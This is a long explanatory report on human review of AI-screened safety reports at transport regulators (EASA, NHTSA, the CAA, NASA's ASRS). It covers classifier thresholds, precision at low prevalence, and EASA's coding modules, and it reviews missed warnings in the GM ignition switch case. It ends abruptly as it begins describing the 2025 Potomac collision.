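# Human review of machine-screened safety reports in transport regulation

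## Safety reports, and why the important ones are hard to find

A safety report is an account of an incident, a hazard or a suspected defect that someone sends to a transport regulator. Reports come from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, train crews, car owners, airlines and manufacturers. A typical report has fields for standard facts, such as the date and the type of vehicle, and a free-text narrative in which the reporter says what happened. Staff then give the report standard labels, such as an event type or a risk class, which is known as coding.

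Most reports call for no action by the regulator. The important reports are the few that do, or would if somebody understood them. Experts cannot study every report, so staff or software sort them first, a step called screening. A report that gets no further expert attention after screening is a set-aside report, and an important report that is set aside is a miss.

### Three reports and where they went

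A few days after a snowstorm, a private pilot was accelerating for take-off at a quiet American airfield when a white pickup truck appeared on the runway. There was no room to stop, so the pilot took off over the truck, clearing it by an unknown distance. An airport employee had let someone drive onto the runway to look for a hubcap. NASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (2026), an issue of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) newsletter, includes the pilot's account. ASRS is a voluntary, confidential scheme run by NASA and funded by the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator. Its analysts remove names from reports, and when they see a hazard they alert an organisation with the power to fix it.

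In Europe, aviation safety reports, known as occurrence reports, usually go through the reporter's employer. Staff tell their company, which must then report to the national authority or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) under Regulation 376/2014. The records then go into one database, the European Central Repository. EASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting in Support of Safety Intelligence* (2026) defines an occurrence as any safety-related event that endangers an aircraft or a person, or could do so if not corrected. The hubcap incident would therefore qualify, even though it caused no damage.

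In the United States, car owners can complain directly to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) through a website or a telephone hotline. Two owners of Rivian R1S electric cars reported that the left rear toe link, a rod that keeps the wheel pointing the right way, had come apart while they were driving. Both cars swerved across several lanes, and one hit another vehicle and a roadside barrier. Because of those two complaints, the agency opened an investigation covering 114,922 vehicles (NHTSA, *Rear Toe Link May Separate*, 2026). Rivian objected that the complaints "do not implicate the joint itself" (Kachwala and Rooprai, *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Nearly 115,000 Rivian Vehicles*, 2026).

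The rail example comes from Australia, where the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) runs a confidential reporting scheme. In October 2025 someone told it that drivers at one depot were unofficially swapping runs to get home two and a half hours early, and as a result were driving for more than five hours without a meal break. ATSB's *Unsafe practices contributing to train driver fatigue* includes both the concern and the replies. The operator had already banned the swaps, said it had no evidence that they continued, and promised daily checks for a month. The national rail regulator was satisfied. American railway workers have a similar channel for reporting close calls, such as a train missing a temporary speed restriction. NASA runs that one too, and has received more than 30,000 reports since 2011.

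In two of these cases the facts are still open to argument, and neither the truck nor the toe links injured anyone. So the harm done is a poor guide to which reports are important. Labeling a report may also have to wait until more is known. A person screening the Rivian complaints on the day they arrived could not have known whether the cause was a design defect, poor repairs or damage from an old collision.

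### What regulators do with them

Sometimes one report is enough to act on, without statistics. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives a defective navigation aid and a confusing procedure as typical grounds for an alert. One alert in 2023 was issued because a published en-route chart and the chart that controllers used showed different directions for a holding pattern, the loop that waiting aircraft fly. An office of the aviation regulator confirmed the discrepancy and gave a date for correcting it.

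The other use is to look across many reports for something that keeps happening, and coding matters a great deal for this. Staff at the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) attach codes that group similar reports so that experts can look for patterns in each group, according to the CAA's page about artificial intelligence. NHTSA puts every complaint into a standard form, and staff in the division that covers a given manufacturer read the complaints about its vehicles daily, according to NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020). A report with a wrong or missing code can drop out of its group, and missing entries are common. France sends more reports than any other European country, and Malka (2026) says in *D'ECCAIRS 2 à l'analyse des événements* that about half of them arrive with at least one mandatory field empty.

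### How many arrive

The European Central Repository received more than 350,000 reports in 2024, the most in any year since at least 2016. Reporting in EASA's member states doubled in eight years, but "our staffing levels didn't, and they won't", according to *AI and Data 4 Safety*, a set of slides by Powel, the agency's head of safety data management. EASA itself received about 18,000 reports in 2024 as a direct overseer of companies and aircraft designs, including follow-ups to earlier reports.

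Britain's CAA received 62,215 reports in 2025, or about 5,200 a month, according to the yearly table in its *Mandatory occurrence reports*. That is almost three times the 21,031 it received in 2015. The CAA's page on artificial intelligence mentions in passing a higher figure of "tens of thousands" every month, but the table is the better source because it gives a count for each year.

Other systems work at a similar scale. ASRS received 11,992 reports in June 2026 alone, according to NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026). NHTSA received 76,304 owner complaints between April 2025 and March 2026, the sum of four quarterly figures in its *Office of Defects Investigation Quarterly Metrics*. British train and freight operators enter around 70,000 accidents, incidents and precursor events a year in their industry's shared database, according to *Safe Insights* from the Rail Safety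 and Standards Board (RSSB).

More reports do not necessarily mean more danger. EASA treats a high reporting rate as a sign that people notice hazards and feel free to mention them, so a regulator would be unwise to reduce its workload by discouraging reports. But growth can be heavily concentrated in one kind of event. According to FLYER's *MORs rise by nearly 40% as GPS jamming increases*, interference with satellite navigation made up about 21% of UK reports in 2023. That is roughly 10,000 reports. Any that described something new about the jamming, or something else that went wrong during it, arrived among thousands of nearly identical reports.

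### From a score to a decision

A text classifier is a program that takes a narrative as input and returns a score, usually a number between 0 and 1. To build one, people collect old reports and mark each as important or not. The program then adjusts its weights until its scores match those marks as closely as possible. In the simplest design, every word has a weight. "Swerved" might raise the score and "catering" might lower it, and the program adds up the weights and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Large language models use word order and context instead of a tally of words, but a developer can also have them return one score per report.

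Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the software passes a report to a person. Suppose the hubcap narrative scores 0.41. With a threshold of 0.5 it becomes a set-aside report, and with a threshold of 0.3 an expert reads it. The score can be read as a 41% chance that the report is important only if someone has compared the software's scores with what later turned out to be true.

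Lowering the threshold can never lose an important report that the software would have caught before, because every report above the old threshold is also above the new one. But it gives experts more reports to read. Choosing a threshold therefore means deciding how many missed reports to accept for a given amount of expert time, and that decision belongs to the regulator, not the software supplier.

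### An example with 100,000 reports

Four terms describe how well screening works.

- Prevalence is the share of all incoming reports that are important.
- Recall is the share of the important reports that screening picks out. (It has nothing to do with vehicle recalls.)
- Precision is the share of the picked-out reports that are in fact important.
- Accuracy is the share of all reports, important or otherwise, that screening puts in the right pile.

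Suppose a regulator receives 100,000 reports a year, of which 50 are important, a prevalence of 0.05%. Its software has 90% recall, so it flags 45 of the 50. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 99,950, or about 4,998 reports.

| | Flagged for an expert | Set aside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Not important | 4,998 | 94,952 | 99,950 |
| Total | 5,043 | 94,957 | 100,000 |

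Precision is 45 out of 5,043, or 0.9%. For any other set of numbers the formula is:

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-flag rate × (1 − prevalence))

With the values above, the numerator is 0.9 × 0.0005 = 0.00045, and the denominator is 0.00045 + 0.05 × 0.9995, or about 0.0504. Nearly all of the denominator comes from unimportant reports, because there are so many of them. To reach a precision of even 10% at the same recall, the software could wrongly flag at most 405 reports a year, a rate of 0.4% instead of 5%.

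The software in this example is still useful. One report in 2,000 is important before screening, compared with one in 112 in the flagged pile. With 250 working days in a year, the experts read about 20 reports a day instead of 400, and they come across an important one a little less than once a week. The rest are false alarms. The five important reports the software missed are among the 94,957 it set aside, about one in every 19,000, and the experts would not find them in their daily work.

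An accuracy figure does not show any of this. The software sorts 94,997 reports correctly, so it is 95.0% accurate. A tool that flagged nothing would be right about all 99,950 unimportant reports, so it would be 99.95% accurate even though it would miss all 50 important ones. A supplier who quotes a high accuracy figure for a task like this has therefore told the regulator almost nothing. It is more useful to ask how many important reports the tool missed and how that number was determined.

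The example's prevalence of 0.05% roughly matches the rate at which NHTSA opens investigations. It opened 38 in the same four quarters that brought its 76,304 complaints, or about one for every 2,000. The comparison is imprecise because one investigation can rest on two complaints or on several hundred, and because manufacturers often recall vehicles without a formal investigation, according to the agency's 2020 account of its processes. In 2019, by the same account, 32,482 of 75,267 complaints, or 43%, involved issues that needed further substantive review, which is a much weaker test than "should lead the regulator to act". NASA's alert rate falls between these two percentages. ASRS issued 35 alerts in June 2026, equal to 0.3% of that month's intake, and 52 in April, equal to 0.5%.

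Prevalence depends heavily on what a regulator decides to count as important, so the regulator should settle that before it tests any software. If 500 of the 100,000 reports were important instead of 50, the same software would have a precision of 8.3%, which looks far better, but it would miss 50 important reports a year instead of five.

### Two kinds of rare signal

The example treats each important report as a separate thing to find, but Powel's slides give a reason to doubt that this is always right. Serious accidents are improbable, and they result either from unusual events or from usual events that combine in an unusual way. Similarly, the warning of an accident may lie in a single unusual report or in an unusual combination of ordinary ones.

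A single report can matter by itself. On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514, approaching Dulles Airport near Washington in cloud, misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Investigators found that six weeks earlier a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. That crew's account was a single report of a flight that landed safely, but it contained nearly everything a regulator needed to know. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that their airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) was created because of the crash.

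Other reports matter only when read alongside similar ones. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into burns that followed side airbag deployments in Ford Explorers, after eight owner complaints and four injury reports from the manufacturer. Someone who reads one such complaint sees an ordinary crash injury. The oddity appears when several people with the same model describe the same burn. The Rivian complaints are a smaller example. One of the cars had been in for earlier service and the other had been in a collision, so each failure had a ready explanation until someone compared them. *NHTSA's Process for Issuing a Recall*, an older agency page, states that no set number of reports has to arrive before NHTSA investigates. Large groups of complaints are easier to find. A simple count would have found the 701 complaints NHTSA had about Honda engines that failed to restart after an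 automatic stop.

Occasionally, the person filing a report points out that the problem is a recurring one. A captain approaching Hayward, California, received a collision warning because of a small aircraft below, complied with it and landed normally. In the narrative, which NASA printed in August 2026, the captain added that this is "a common problem at this location" and that the design of the airspace funnels small aircraft to that point. Pilots and controllers can recognize such patterns because they return to the same place week after week, whereas a car owner knows only one car.

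A classifier that scores each narrative separately may detect the first kind of signal, at least where the event resembles something in the reports it learned from. It can miss the second kind even if it scores every report sensibly, because no single report contains the evidence. Suppose the software treated the eight burn complaints as ordinary reports, each with a 5% chance of being flagged. The chance that an expert would see at least two of the eight is then about 6%. This calculation assumes the scores are independent. In practice, similar narratives tend to get similar scores, so the experts are more likely to see most of the group or none of it.

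## Following a report through the software, and where it can be lost

Before a regulator can judge whether people check the software well enough, it needs a table showing what happens to a single report between arrival and storage. The table has one row for every point where the report changes form or changes hands. In each row, staff record what comes in, what goes out, whether a person or a program made the change, whether anyone can still see the earlier version, and who is responsible for the step. Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026), which came out of an industry forum in Brussels, lists model performance, data quality, human review and escalation among the things that need a named owner before a tool goes into use.

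A report can be lost in two ways. It can be set aside, so that no expert sees it, or it can reach an expert with its importance hidden by a wrong label or a summary that leaves out the key sentence. The map has to cover both, because a badly summarised report still counts as "reviewed" in the statistics.

### Five steps at EASA

Powel divides EASA's processing into five steps: receive, encode (the agency's word for code), allocate to experts, update and store. The table below applies the map to these steps and includes the AI functions that EASA planned for 2025.

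| Step | What software does | What people do | How a report can be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive | Takes in forms, files and direct transfers; fills some fields by rule | Company staff decide what to send | The company never sends it, or a detail has no matching field |
| Encode | Proposes codes, a summary and a risk class | Data staff check and complete them | Wrong code, low risk class, or a summary without the telling detail |
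| Allocate | Supplies the codes that point to a desk | Data staff distribute reports; experts review them | Wrong desk, or early closure |
| Update | Compares a follow-up with the existing record and proposes changes | Data staff accept or reject the changes | Wrong merger, or a follow-up that never joins its record |
| Store | Holds the record in EASA's database and the European Central Repository | Analysts search for patterns | The record does not match the search |

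Reports reach EASA through an online form, an uploaded file or a direct link from a company's own safety software. A company has 72 hours to file after it learns of an event, and it picks one of five forms, such as flight operations or technical. EASA says the portal then automatically maps the entries to a standard list of codes. Ordinary rules, without AI, fill in more fields. If an operator flies only one type of aircraft, the software enters the aircraft type, undercarriage and propulsion. These entries should nearly always be right, but the rule would produce errors if the operator bought a second type and nobody updated it, and the faulty records would still look complete.

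Coding errors are common even without AI. EASA (2024) gave examples in a webinar for the companies it oversees. Reporters often choose the code for air traffic management when an aircraft strays from its assigned altitude and no controller was involved. They also tend to file medical events under cabin safety. London Gatwick airport appears under at least six names, so a search for one can miss reports filed under the others. A defect report that lacks the aircraft's registration and model is hard to act on, because nobody can tell which type has the defect.

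A wrong code can send a report to the wrong expert. EASA's data team distributes reports within the agency. Staff check the quality of each occurrence record and either investigate or close it, and a certification manager or team leader reviews any corrective action. A misdirected report is hard to notice because the expert who receives it may judge it correctly within their own field. For example, a cabin equipment specialist who finds nothing wrong with the cabin equipment will close the report.

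EASA keeps one record per occurrence, so when several reports describe the same occurrence, staff have to update the existing record. In 2023 the agency received 11,144 reports about 6,852 occurrences, which meant matching a report to an existing record thousands of times. The details staff use to do this are unreliable, because reporters enter a headline or their company's approval number where the reference number belongs, or give the date of the report instead of the date of the event. If staff merge reports of two separate events, one event is no longer recorded separately, and if they miss a match, the information about a single event is split between two records.

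A stored report can still be useful if an analyst finds it later, but the search for wider patterns has its own criteria. EASA keeps a list of "safety issues", which are weaknesses in the European aviation system as a whole. *Introduction to Occurrence Reporting* (Poralla, 2026) explains that a candidate must affect more than one aircraft type, organisation, country or the like, and that a single occurrence need not lead to a new issue. These criteria are sensible for a list that guides Europe-wide planning, but they also mean that a one-off report nobody acted on at allocation has little chance of being picked up at this stage.

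### The three AI modules

EASA planned three modules to help with this work. Module A, the information extractor, identifies a report's topics, writes a summary, produces a formatted version of the narrative and infers the mandatory fields. Module B handles follow-up reports. It highlights where their narrative and fields differ from the existing record and proposes changes. Module C proposes a risk class.

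According to the notes on Powel's slides, the process will still need people, but less than it does now. EASA intends to keep retraining the models on user feedback, and to offer them to all member states once testing is complete. If staff accept a wrong proposal because they are busy, it may enter the training data as a correct answer. If many national authorities use the same model, a mistake that one office used to make could appear in every country's records.

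Module A also weakens a check. EASA asks reporters to justify their codes in the narrative so a reader can compare the two. If one program both writes the formatted narrative and infers the codes, the narrative and codes will usually agree, even when both are wrong. The comparison is informative only if the reader has the reporter's own words.

Powel gave target dates of the second quarter of 2025 for module C and the fourth quarter for A and B, but these dates do not prove that the modules are in use. In May 2026 EASA said Data4Safety, the programme that hosts the modules, was in its operational phase. But the early results it mentioned were methods for finding unstable landing approaches in flight data, which is a different task from coding reports. A national authority that relies on EASA's coding should therefore ask which modules are running, since when, and on which reports.

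### How the risk class is built

The European Risk Classification Scheme (ERCS) gives each occurrence a letter for severity and a number for probability. It rates what could have happened, regardless of the actual outcome. According to EASA, the scorer answers three questions.

1. What type of accident could this most likely have become? The scheme calls the answer the key risk area. Examples are a collision on the runway, an aircraft upset (a loss of normal controlled flight) and a runway excursion.
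2. How many people could have died in that accident? This answer and the key risk area together give the letter.
3. How close did the event come to that accident? The scorer looks at the barriers, meaning the defences that could have stopped it, and this gives the number.

The letter and number together pick out a cell in a risk matrix. For the pilot who took off over a truck during the search for a hubcap, the key risk area would be a collision on the runway. The possible loss of life, and so the severity, is limited because a light aircraft and a pickup truck carry few people. But the escape was very narrow, because the defences that should have kept the truck off the runway had failed and only the pilot's last-second decision remained.

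The first question matters most. If the scorer picks the wrong type of accident, the estimate of deaths and the list of barriers will also be for the wrong accident. This error can lower both halves of the score while leaving them consistent with each other.

Module C covers every part of this, proposing the key risk area, the loss-of-life category and the state of the barriers. It also detects scores already in a report and converts them from RAT and ARMS, two methods aviation organisations use for their own risk scoring. European authorities must use ERCS or an approved conversion, while companies may choose their own method. Conversion saves work, but it carries the company's judgement into the regulator's record, so if an airline underrated an event, the converted score will also be too low.

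According to EASA's *Effective Aviation Safety Occurrence Reporting Systems*, the competent authority must review each report's risk classification, amend it if necessary and endorse it. This puts a human in the loop, at least on paper, but whether the review adds anything depends on what the reviewer sees. A reviewer who sees only a converted score and a button to endorse it will probably miss errors that they could catch by reading the narrative and scoring the event afresh.

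### A tool that approves reports by itself

Software processes some reports before they reach a regulator. Lufthansa's IT subsidiary, Lufthansa Industry Solutions, offers a tool called the AI Co-Validator, which works inside safety-management software that airlines use. It learns from a customer's old reports and proposes an event classification for each new one. According to the company's *Innovation meets responsibility*, the tool approves a report automatically if the proposed classification matches the reporter's or if the tool's confidence exceeds a set level.

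Because that rule says "or", a report goes through when the reporter and the tool choose the same label, even if the tool's confidence is low. A report can also go through when they choose different labels, if the tool's confidence is high. A buyer should ask whose label stands in that case. A person reviews the report only when the labels differ and confidence is low.

The confidence level also works in the opposite direction from a screening threshold, because nobody checks the classification of a report that scores above it. A screening score rates how likely a report is to be important, while the confidence score rates how likely its label is to be correct. A report can be an obvious case of turbulence and also be important for some other reason.

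New kinds of event are a particular problem because many classifiers divide 100% among a fixed set of labels. If none of the labels describes an event, the tool may still give "turbulence" 94% simply because every other label fits worse. Flight Safety Foundation sensibly recommends that software refer low-confidence cases to people, but this wrong label has a high score, so the case would not be referred.

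Approving a report does not close it. The report then goes to the relevant department, at any hour, and the company states that people always make the final decision on risk. An error is therefore more likely to give the report the wrong code or send it to the wrong department than to keep it from reaching anyone. But a wrong code may then reach the regulator. Powel notes that airlines already use tools similar to EASA's to meet their reporting duties.

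### What other regulators have disclosed

According to Britain's CAA, it was running a pilot in spring 2026 to test whether AI could help staff sort and label mandatory reports faster and more accurately. *The CAA's Response to Emerging AI-Enabled Automation* (2024) had already listed categorising safety reports as a possible use. In that strategy, the CAA promises a "human-first approach" and tells staff who use consumer tools such as ChatGPT not to rely solely on the output. It would allow AI to support or automate decisions, primarily in low-risk applications. Labelling a single report looks low-risk, but the labels together determine which reports the experts see side by side, so a regulator should assess the risk of labelling the whole stream.

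France's aviation safety authority, DSAC, has a tool of some kind. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's programme, Malka, DSAC's head of safety risk assessment and analysis, presented it at the Brussels forum in a talk subtitled "Powered by AI—Validated by Humans". Anyone who wants to copy the French arrangement would need to find out what validation involves, because checking every proposed field against the narrative is a very different job from glancing at a completed form.

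Sources on American aviation contain more announcements of AI tools than descriptions of how they are used. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *AI Strategy* for 2026–27 sets out the aim of using language software to find recurring themes in voluntary safety reports, maintenance logs and "confidential close-call narratives". It gives the example of ASIAS, a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) programme that combines operational, maintenance and environmental data to look for emerging risks. In June 2026 the FAA also announced models meant to identify locations that cause more problems than normal (Werner, 2026, *FAA Announces AI Models To Fix Its Safety And Congestion Issues*). These tools look for patterns across many records and could help with warnings that no single report contains, but they do not show how anyone screens an individual report when it arrives. Dubois's *EASA, FAA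 And IATA Plan Growing AI Use For Incident Analysis* likewise quotes senior executives on using AI to detect trends in incident reports.

For NASA's ASRS, the map needs an extra row for the step where analysts remove names. A program that reads only the cleaned version of a report has less information than the analyst who read the original, so the map should show which version each tool receives.

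For cars, NHTSA makes the strongest promise of human review. It wrote in a flow chart from about 2019 that "Agency technical experts review each and every call, letter, and online report". Experts screen each complaint, may contact the owner, and pass some complaints on for analysis of the hazard's severity, its likelihood and the number of vehicles affected. NHTSA has recently received about 305 complaints per working day. Reading them at five minutes each would take about 25 hours, the full-time work of three to four people. The promise is feasible, but "review" could mean anything from a glance to a phone call. In May 2023, the Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that NHTSA had only partly set up and applied its risk-based method for analysing defects.

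NHTSA's *Privacy Impact Assessment*, signed in August 2026, describes the database that holds the complaints. Software checks that dates and numbers are in the right fields and that each vehicle identification number is valid, though a valid number may still belong to the wrong car. The document does not mention AI, but this is only weak evidence that NHTSA uses none, because the document is about personal data rather than methods of analysis.

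Two other sources on American agencies are worth checking, with some caution. Federal law and policy require the US Department of Transportation to list its uses of AI, and the list is now called the *DOT Consolidated Super Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026). Its catalogue entry was last changed in October 2026 but gives the period covered as 1 October to 15 November 2025, so the list may be a year out of date. BriefGlance's *USDOT Deploys AI Workforce to Remake US Transportation Systems* (2025) reports that the department planned to use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, from the software company Salesforce to produce safety alerts from incident data and to help people file complaints. The complaint portals it mentions are for airlines and commercial motor vehicles, so it is not evidence that agents screen the defect complaints that car owners send to NHTSA.

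### Does consistency hide the unusual?

One of EASA's reasons for automating is consistency. Powel says a machine "does the same thing every time", but also asks whether the tools will "smooth the data to the extent that important elements are missed".

A program trained on old records tends to give a new report the label that similar reports received. Suppose 19 out of 20 reports with a certain mix of words were about turbulence, and the twentieth describes a mechanical fault that happened to show up in rough air. The program will probably label that one turbulence too. Human coders would sometimes make the same mistake, but not all of them would, and a few odd codes in the database might make an analyst curious. If the software makes the same mistake every time, there are no odd codes for an analyst to notice.

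Consistency also helps with rare signals. If every report about Gatwick has the same airport code, a cluster of strange events there is easier to find. Powel points out that adding codes takes a machine no extra time, so the record of that twentieth report could include codes for both turbulence and the mechanical symptom. A tired coder might have stopped after turbulence. Powel raises smoothing as a question but gives no measurements. The answer probably depends on whether the tool assigns one label or many.

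A more radical option in the same slides is to stop fitting reports into a fixed list of codes. Software would identify the ideas in each narrative, group similar ones and look for connections between the groups. Powel expects that this would make today's code lists "almost obsolete". An event without a code would no longer be a problem. Someone would still have to check the grouping, because an unusual report can be overlooked in a large group just as it can under a common label.

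### Two layers of interpretation

The other worry is how many times a report is rewritten. A pilot or mechanic tells the company what happened. The company's safety staff, perhaps with an AI tool, prepare a version for the authority. The authority's data staff, perhaps with another AI tool, prepare a version for the experts. Powel asks who changes the account at each stage, and how layers of AI compare with layers of safety staff.

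Processing reports in layers is not new. EASA complained in 2024 that companies were "processing already processed reports" and that poor quality left the reports with little value. People drop details too, but AI may change how closely the errors are related. Suppose five airlines each receive a report of the same new hazard, and each has a 10% chance of dropping the crucial detail. If the airlines make their mistakes independently, the chance that all five drop it is one in 100,000. If all five use the same tool, and the tool either handles this kind of detail or does not, the chance could be as high as one in ten. With real tools, the chance would fall somewhere in between, because pilots describe the same hazard in different words.

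The order of the layers also matters. However good the regulator's software is, it cannot restore a sentence that the airline's summary left out if it receives only the summary.

In an invented example, a first officer reports that on approach, in moderate turbulence, the aircraft rolled briefly to the left as the flaps extended. The crew corrected the roll, and a flight attendant sprained a wrist. The last sentence of the report adds that the same aircraft had done the same thing on Tuesday, in smooth air. That sentence makes the report important, because turbulence cannot explain the roll on Tuesday.

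The first officer picks "turbulence" from the menu. The airline's tool chooses the same category, so it approves the classification and nobody checks it. A second program writes a summary for the authority that lists turbulence on approach, a brief roll and one minor injury. The summary omits the report's mention of Tuesday, which concerned a different flight. The airline's risk score is low because the worst outcome was a sprained wrist.

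At the authority, software reads the summary and proposes codes for turbulence and a cabin injury. For the key risk area it proposes "other injuries", with little potential loss of life. The airline's converted score is also low. A member of staff sees that these are all consistent and endorses the classification. The report goes to a cabin safety expert, who correctly concludes that this was a minor injury in ordinary turbulence and closes it. If the summary had included the sentence about Tuesday, the key risk area might well have been aircraft upset, with everyone on board at risk, and the report would have belonged with an expert on flight controls.

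Nine days later a mechanic finds a worn part in the flap mechanism. The airline files this as a maintenance defect, with a new reference number and the date of the discovery. Neither the authority's software nor the person checking its proposals matches it to the earlier record. An analyst who searches for flap defects will find the worn part but miss the roll, which is recorded as turbulence.

Every decision in this chain was reasonable given the information available to the person or program making it. Rereading the authority's file would not reveal the mistake, because the summary, the codes and the risk class all agree. The sentence about Tuesday exists only in the airline's system, so a reviewer at the authority would have to ask for the original narrative to find it.

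## What people and fixed rules missed before machine learning

Screening software should be judged against the human process it would replace, including what that process missed. Two American cases have unusually full official records because people died and auditors or investigators then reviewed the files. In both cases, a warning could fail in four ways.

- **Never filed.** Nobody sent a report.
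- **Not picked out.** A report arrived, but screening set it aside.
- **Not connected.** Someone studied the report but did not link it to the other reports that gave it its meaning.
- **Not acted on.** Someone understood the danger, and the organisation still did nothing.

### The General Motors ignition switch

In several small General Motors (GM) cars, the ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, for instance when the driver's knee touched the keys. The engine then stopped, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the air bags did not inflate in a crash. GM notified the regulator of the defect on 7 February 2014, initially covering 619,122 cars, according to its consent order with NHTSA (2014). It eventually recalled 8.7 million vehicles in the United States. By June 2015 its compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths and 229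 injuries.

DOT Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) found that NHTSA had held evidence of the GM ignition switch defect for more than ten years. The auditors reported that NHTSA received 9,266 complaints about the affected models between January 2003 and the recall. GM also sent the agency about 15,600 field reports, which describe faults in vehicles already on the road, and about 2,000 reports of deaths and injuries. These totals cover every kind of fault, so the number about the switch was smaller.

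Some of the reports pointed clearly to the ignition switch. In September 2003 the driver of a Saturn Ion complained that the engine had cut out three times when a knee hit the keys, twice at 65 miles per hour. NHTSA's contractors coded this as a problem with the headlight switch. In June 2005 the owner of a Chevrolet Cobalt sent NHTSA a copy of a letter to GM, which said "the ignition turn switch is poorly installed". GM also filed its own reports of the defect under different codes, one under engine cooling, another under electrical faults and a related service bulletin under steering. A search for any one of these codes would have found only part of the evidence.

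### One screener and 330 complaints a day

From 2010 NHTSA screened complaints in two stages, and the auditors observed this process. One employee looked at every complaint. In 2014 there were nearly 78,000, or about 330 per working day. This employee spent roughly half of each day on other duties, which left about four hours for screening, or 44 seconds per complaint. The screener forwarded about 10% to eight advanced screeners and set aside the rest.

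The screener had no formal guidance. The head of the division described his own supervision of the work as "minimal", and the auditors called the arrangement a possible single point of failure. By informal custom, the screener forwarded most complaints about air bags that failed to inflate and gave engine problems low priority. This worked badly for the ignition switch, because the engine complaints held evidence of the cause, while only the deadly result appeared in the air bag complaints.

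The advanced screeners were supposed to search for similar complaints, but four of the eight said they did not do so consistently. Three who handled air bag incidents had no training in air bags. In late 2013, about 57% of the complaints they closed had no recorded justification.

NHTSA also used fixed rules and statistical tests to sort the manufacturers' data, including a text filter for field reports. In the second quarter of 2012, GM began sending most of its documents as .docx files, which the filter could not read. Over the next seven quarters, NHTSA received 13 reports on Cobalt air bags that the auditors thought might concern the switch. Staff reviewed one of them, and nobody noticed the filter problem until after the recall. Comparing the number of files received with the number processed would have exposed it.

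In 2011 NHTSA compared 22 models with possible air bag problems. The Cobalt ranked 15th for consumer complaints, but fourth for deaths and second for injuries. Ranking the cars by number of complaints would have put it too far down the list.

### Why no investigation opened

By 2007, finding the Cobalt's ignition switch problem no longer depended on screening complaints. A Wisconsin state trooper who had studied a fatal Cobalt crash concluded that the switch had probably moved and stopped the air bags from inflating. The trooper had also found five complaints on NHTSA's website about Cobalt ignition switches turning off during driving. GM gave NHTSA the trooper's report in June 2007, and two NHTSA employees reviewed the file. One, an analyst, left the position of the switch out of the written review. The other, an air bag investigator, noted it but blamed the air bags' failure on the long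 delay between the car's first and final impacts. NHTSA's crash investigators had suggested the switch as a possible cause that April, but the defects office told the auditors that its staff had not reviewed their report.

In September 2007 a screener proposed an investigation into air bags that failed to inflate in the Cobalt and the Ion, citing 29 crashes, 11 injuries and four deaths. The screener did not mention the ignition switch. A panel turned the proposal down in November without recording why. According to staff, the panel believed the air bags had not inflated because the drivers were not wearing seat belts and the cars had left the road. The air bag investigator also argued that comparable cars had a similar rate of complaints.

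A senior official who had missed the meeting wrote that the proposal "looks like one we want to jump on". The screener was assigned to monitor the problem but left in 2008, and nobody took over.

In 2010 two employees reviewed the findings on another fatal Cobalt crash, and neither reported them. One said that screening was not part of the job, and the other would have noted only problems with engines, power trains and speed control. From the start of 2013 until the recall, NHTSA received 926 complaints about the affected models, and the first screener forwarded 27. Eleven of the 27 alleged that the front air bags had failed to inflate. The advanced screeners closed all 11, with notes such as "no actionable trend indicated".

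According to the Associated Press' *U.S. auto safety agency admits flaws, starts reforms after GM case* (2015), NHTSA later acknowledged that its staff had not understood air bag technology and had failed to challenge what GM told them. GM may also have withheld important information, but the auditors did not examine whether it had.

### What the 2023 audit found

NHTSA agreed to all 17 of the auditors' recommendations but was slow to make the changes. In a follow-up, DOT Office of Inspector General (2016) found that the agency had written a training plan but not carried it out. That year NHTSA began to reorganise its defects office. Investigators had specialised in vehicle systems, but each new division covered a group of manufacturers. This was a sensible response to the ignition switch case, because the same team would now see reports of a model's engines stalling and its air bags failing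 to deploy. The drawback is that reports about a faulty part sold to several manufacturers can be split among several divisions.

The reformed office seems to pick out a much larger share of complaints. In 2014 the screener forwarded about 10%, while in 2019 NHTSA counted 43% as needing further substantive review, though the two categories may not match exactly.

The inspector general returned to the subject in *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), and most of the problems it found arose after the first screening. Of 182 potential defects under review in September 2021, 74 had no priority score, including some involving fires and fuel leaks. The auditors also followed the two highest-scoring issues in each of the five divisions. More than eight months later, NHTSA was still reviewing five of the ten. Three of those five had a "red" risk score, meaning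 the issue needed investigative action, but the procedures did not require anyone to open an investigation.

Connecting reports was also still difficult because each division kept its potential defects in its own database. NHTSA had planned to use these databases for six months but used them for nearly six years. In the auditors' sample from 2018 and 2019, 26 of 27 investigations missed their time targets. Preliminary evaluations, which should take 120 days, had been open for 617 days on average.

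The office grew from 54 people in 2016 to 88 in 2021 but opened about as many investigations as before. NHTSA says this is because it now talks to manufacturers earlier and more often, so they recall vehicles without a formal investigation. That may well be true, but the talks often left no record. In one case NHTSA declined to investigate because it assumed, after a discussion, that the manufacturer would soon act. Four months later the manufacturer could not remember the discussion and had done nothing.

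Screening software that picks out a greater number of important reports will lengthen the queue for the people who decide what to do about them, unless the regulator adds staff or makes decisions faster.

### The collision over Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter flying along the Potomac River hit a PSA Airlines jet about to land at Reagan National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was following a charted path called Route 4, and the jet was approaching runway 33 on a path that crosses the river.

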